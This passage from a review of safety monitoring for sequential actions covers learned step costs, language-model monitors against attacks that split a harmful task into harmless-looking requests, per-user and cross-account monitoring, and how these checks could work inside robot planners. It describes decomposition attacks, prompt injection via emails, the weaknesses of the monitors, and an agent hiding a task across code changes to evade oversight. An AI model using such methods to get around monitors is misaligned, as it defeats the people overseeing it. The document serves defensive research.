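The model is a recurrent neural network. It uses its summary of earlier steps to give each step t a probability of being safe, p[t]. The probability that the whole sequence is safe is the product of these:

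P(safe) = p[1] × p[2] × … × p[T]

Training pushes this product towards one for safe sequences and towards zero for unsafe ones. A single very low p[t] is enough to make the product small, so the network can learn to put the blame on the step that completes the harmful pattern. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives each step a cost:

c[t] = −log p[t]

The example below uses invented probabilities for the fire exits, where A is closing the east exit and B is closing the west exit.

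| Plan | Probability for first step | Probability for second step | Whole plan safe | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.99 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.02 |
| BB | 0.99 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.02 |
| AB | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2% | 3.92 |

A limit of 0.1 on the total cost allows AA and BB but blocks AB. A fixed cost for each action can't do this, but here the cost of B depends on the network's summary of what came before. The summary serves the same purpose as the automaton's state, except that the network learns what to keep in it.

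A planner could add the summary to its state and use these costs like any others. Low and Kumar didn't test this. They used the costs to train agents by reinforcement learning, mostly on simulated movement tasks. In one task, a car had to drive in circles without spending more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The target was for at least 90% of runs to obey the rule throughout, and the trained agents generally reached it.

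For that result, the researchers collected about 400,000 sequences per task and labelled them with a program that already contained the rule. The network then classified 97% to 99% of sequences correctly. Without such a program, people would have to label the sequences, and rare combinations might not appear at all. If a building closes each of two exits on 1% of days, independently, 400,000 days of records would include about 40 days with both closed. If it closes each exit on 0.1% of days, the records would probably include none. The 90% target also allows one run in ten to be unsafe.

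*TraCeS* (2025) describes a later method that also learns a cost for each step from labels on whole sequences. On most of its tasks, the agents kept their safety cost within the limit, although the method had no access to the true cost or the limit. It also needed far fewer labelled sequences than the comparable method it was tested against. In a simulated walking task, its estimates were less consistent for sequences close to the limit. This could be a problem for planners, because a plan that achieves its goal as efficiently as possible often uses most of the allowed safety cost.

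### Monitors that read requests together

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested a sequential monitor for language models on DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks they compiled. The tasks are to provide information, produce images or act as an agent, and each has a version divided into requests that look harmless. Attacks using the divided versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

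Chen and colleagues attribute this to safety training that targets harm only in the latest request. Their monitor, a language model outside the conversation, evaluates the first request alone, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on. In Maya's case, the second question alone looks like a search for a restaurant that seats 40, but the two questions together look like an attempt to narrow down the venue of a Monday event for 40 people. If the monitor also had the information that the venue was secret, it could flag the conversation before the assistant gave the second answer.

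A small model with carefully written instructions achieved a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect unsafe content, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It remained effective when the researchers searched automatically for weaknesses. The researchers conclude that defending against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

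That conclusion applies to attacks whose requests are all in one conversation. The 93% also means little without a false alarm rate, since a monitor that blocked every conversation would stop every attack.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations, including some that used Chen and colleagues' instructions, on about 6,200 agent transcripts they built partly from DecomposedHarm. They set each monitor's sensitivity so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. At that setting, Google's Gemma 4 model, using two versions of Chen and colleagues' instructions, flagged 94% and 95% of harmful conversations.

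The detection rate therefore remains high at a known false-alarm rate of 10%, but that many false alarms would be far too many for most services. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with these rates could raise more than 100 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### When is a flag early enough, but justified?

DecomposedHarm counts a flag as a success if it comes at or before the request that makes the harm possible. A monitor could therefore earn credit by flagging the first request, when there might be no evidence of harm. Pramod and colleagues also require the flag to be justified. They count only the monitor's first flag and define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall harmful goal.

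One of their transcripts has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent first commits to something harmful in message 25, commits to the overall goal in message 67 and acts on it in message 68. A first flag at message 14 is too early, one at message 40 counts, and one at message 70 is too late.

The table gives results for divided tasks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and at most 10% false alarms. The last two columns may use different sensitivity settings, because the researchers chose the best setting for each measure.

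| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging its overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The user's requests and tool results so far (Chen and colleagues' basic instructions) | 94% | 14% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
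| Quotations that a first model picks out from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading earlier messages helped the monitors detect harm. Even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only half the time, and nearly all the others came too early. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the sensitivity settings on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered Gemma's window scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

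An early flag still prevents the harm, and many early flags marked steps that prepared for it. When Pramod and colleagues started the scoring window four messages earlier, the five monitors they examined scored 14 to 27 points higher. But harmless tasks may begin in the same way.

To test whether monitors could tell the difference, the researchers copied harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused to continue. In some copies, it refused at the first harmful step and so did nothing harmful. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, apparently reacting partly to how harmful the request sounded. A planner with a similar monitor might be unable to close even one exit, because that is the first step towards closing both.

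The benchmark also includes prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through an email or web page. In these tests, the monitor that judged the conversation's overall intent did little better than chance, while the monitor that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless cases almost perfectly. This is encouraging for planners, which produce actions and predicted states but may have no conversation to monitor.

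One language model wrote all the agents' messages and the tools' replies, and language models decided where the harm window opened for the divided tasks. Two models independently marked the opening in 40 conversations and chose the same message in 67.5% of them. The exact window scores are therefore less reliable than the finding that most badly timed flags came early.

### Parts in separate conversations

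A monitor that reads only one conversation can't connect requests spread across several. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that keep a record for each user. To make the test realistic, they looked for questions that weak models couldn't answer and well-guarded models refused. Only about 1% of 4,800 candidate questions passed their filters, including 50 on biology.

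GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly and 19% under the best jailbreak tested. An attack that divided the questions and used a weak model to combine the replies got 51% right. The questions were multiple-choice, and the weak model alone did little better than guessing.

The researchers' defence scores every request for signs of harm and keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones, however old. For each new request, a language model reads this collection and judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful user gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Llama 3 70B scored 0.71 when it judged requests separately and 0.86 when it read the collection. A much smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The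 collection seems to be most useful when a capable model reads it.

A score of 0.86 means a harmless user would look more suspicious than a harmful one about one time in seven. False alarms increased considerably when harmful requests were only a small share of a user's traffic. The defence also collects only requests that look at least slightly suspicious, so it has a weakness similar to that of a running total to which some steps add nothing.

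Giving a monitor more history may not be enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Josh Hills, Ida Caspary and Asa Cooper Stickland (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors given more of the history missed the task, while one that tracked suspicious signs as they built up caught it.

Records for each user work only if the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. A follow-up by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), removed this requirement by grouping requests by content. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then converts the request into a numerical code and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material from different accounts, or a single request looks suspicious enough,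 a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

The researchers tested the system on simulated cyberattacks mixed with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. It caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. A large provider may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

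### What would these checks need inside a planner?

| Design | What it remembers | Who must foresee the harmful combination | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security automaton | One of a fixed set of states | The person who writes the rule | Combinations that no rule covers |
| RoboGuard | A map, and its position in the current plan | The designer in general terms, a language model in detail | Missing formulas, an inaccurate map, goals split between plans |
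| Learned sequence cost | A learned summary of earlier steps | Nobody in advance, but someone must label examples | Combinations that are rare in the examples |
| Sequential monitor | The conversation so far | A language model | Goals split between conversations, flags that come too early |
| Record for each user | The user's most suspicious requests | A language model | Parts that look ordinary, users with several accounts |
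| Monitor across accounts | Groups of similar requests | A language model | Very large amounts of harmless traffic |

Ramnauth and colleagues observe that guardrails can offer broad coverage with weak enforcement, or strong enforcement with a limited scope. Language-model monitors have broad coverage because they may recognise a combination that nobody listed, but they give no guarantee. Security automata offer strong enforcement with a limited scope. Inside a planner, all of these designs would depend on what the planner's states contain.

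An automaton needs an input signal showing that the robot has closed the west exit. RoboGuard's planner works with named actions and places, so producing that signal is simple. A planner that learns from images may represent the same closure only as a small change in a latent representation. Wang and colleagues point out that hazards in such representations can be difficult to audit. Models that represent separate objects and their positions are easier to inspect, but they may miss rare or hidden objects.

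A designer could train a detector to recognise door closures in the latent, but if it missed the first closure, the automaton would stay in the wrong state and allow the second. A sensor on each door would be more reliable. A learned sequence cost can work directly from latents, though it can't use details that the encoder has dropped.

The check also needs a record that covers every level of the planner. Pramod and colleagues recommend watching the coordinator in a similar case, where one agent coordinates several others, because if each of the others receives one part of a harmful task, none of their records reveals the whole. In a hierarchical planner, the upper level is the coordinator, so its list of subgoals is the natural place to look for a divided goal. Subgoals don't specify how the lower level reaches them, so the record must also include what the lower level did. It should contain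 actual events, because the planner often revises its plans before completing them.

The record would have to survive restarts, and if several robots work in the building, they would need to share it. This is easy with an automaton, since the robots would only have to agree on which of three states the building is in. It takes much more computation with a monitor that rereads the whole record at every step. For 70 messages of equal length, such a monitor reads about 35 times as much text as one that reads each message once, and for 7,000 messages, about 3,500 times as much.

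How long a check takes also determines which plans it can cover. A planner may compare thousands of candidate plans before each action. An automaton could check all of them, but a language model would probably have time to read only the one the planner chose. RoboGuard suggests a compromise, in which a language model writes the formulas once and an automaton applies them to every candidate until the map changes.

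Finally, the check has to withstand the planner's own search, which tends to find errors in any cost it minimises. A learned sequence cost is the most vulnerable, because the planner can calculate which small changes to a plan would lower the plan's score. Low and Kumar's results are mildly reassuring, because they trained agents against the learned cost and then measured safety with the true rule. But the training examples for that cost came from an agent learning the same tasks, so they probably covered most of what the new agents tried. RoboGuard was less effective when the program generating the jailbreaks had access to RoboGuard's internal state, and a planner that minimised a check's score would have a similar advantage.

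A designer can reduce this risk by using the check only to accept or reject finished plans, so that its score never guides the search. The planner could still propose plans until an unsafe one passed, so it should stop after a few rejections and ask a person. Where possible, the check should also use different sensors and training data from the planner. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that evaluating behaviour with a world model gives good evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.
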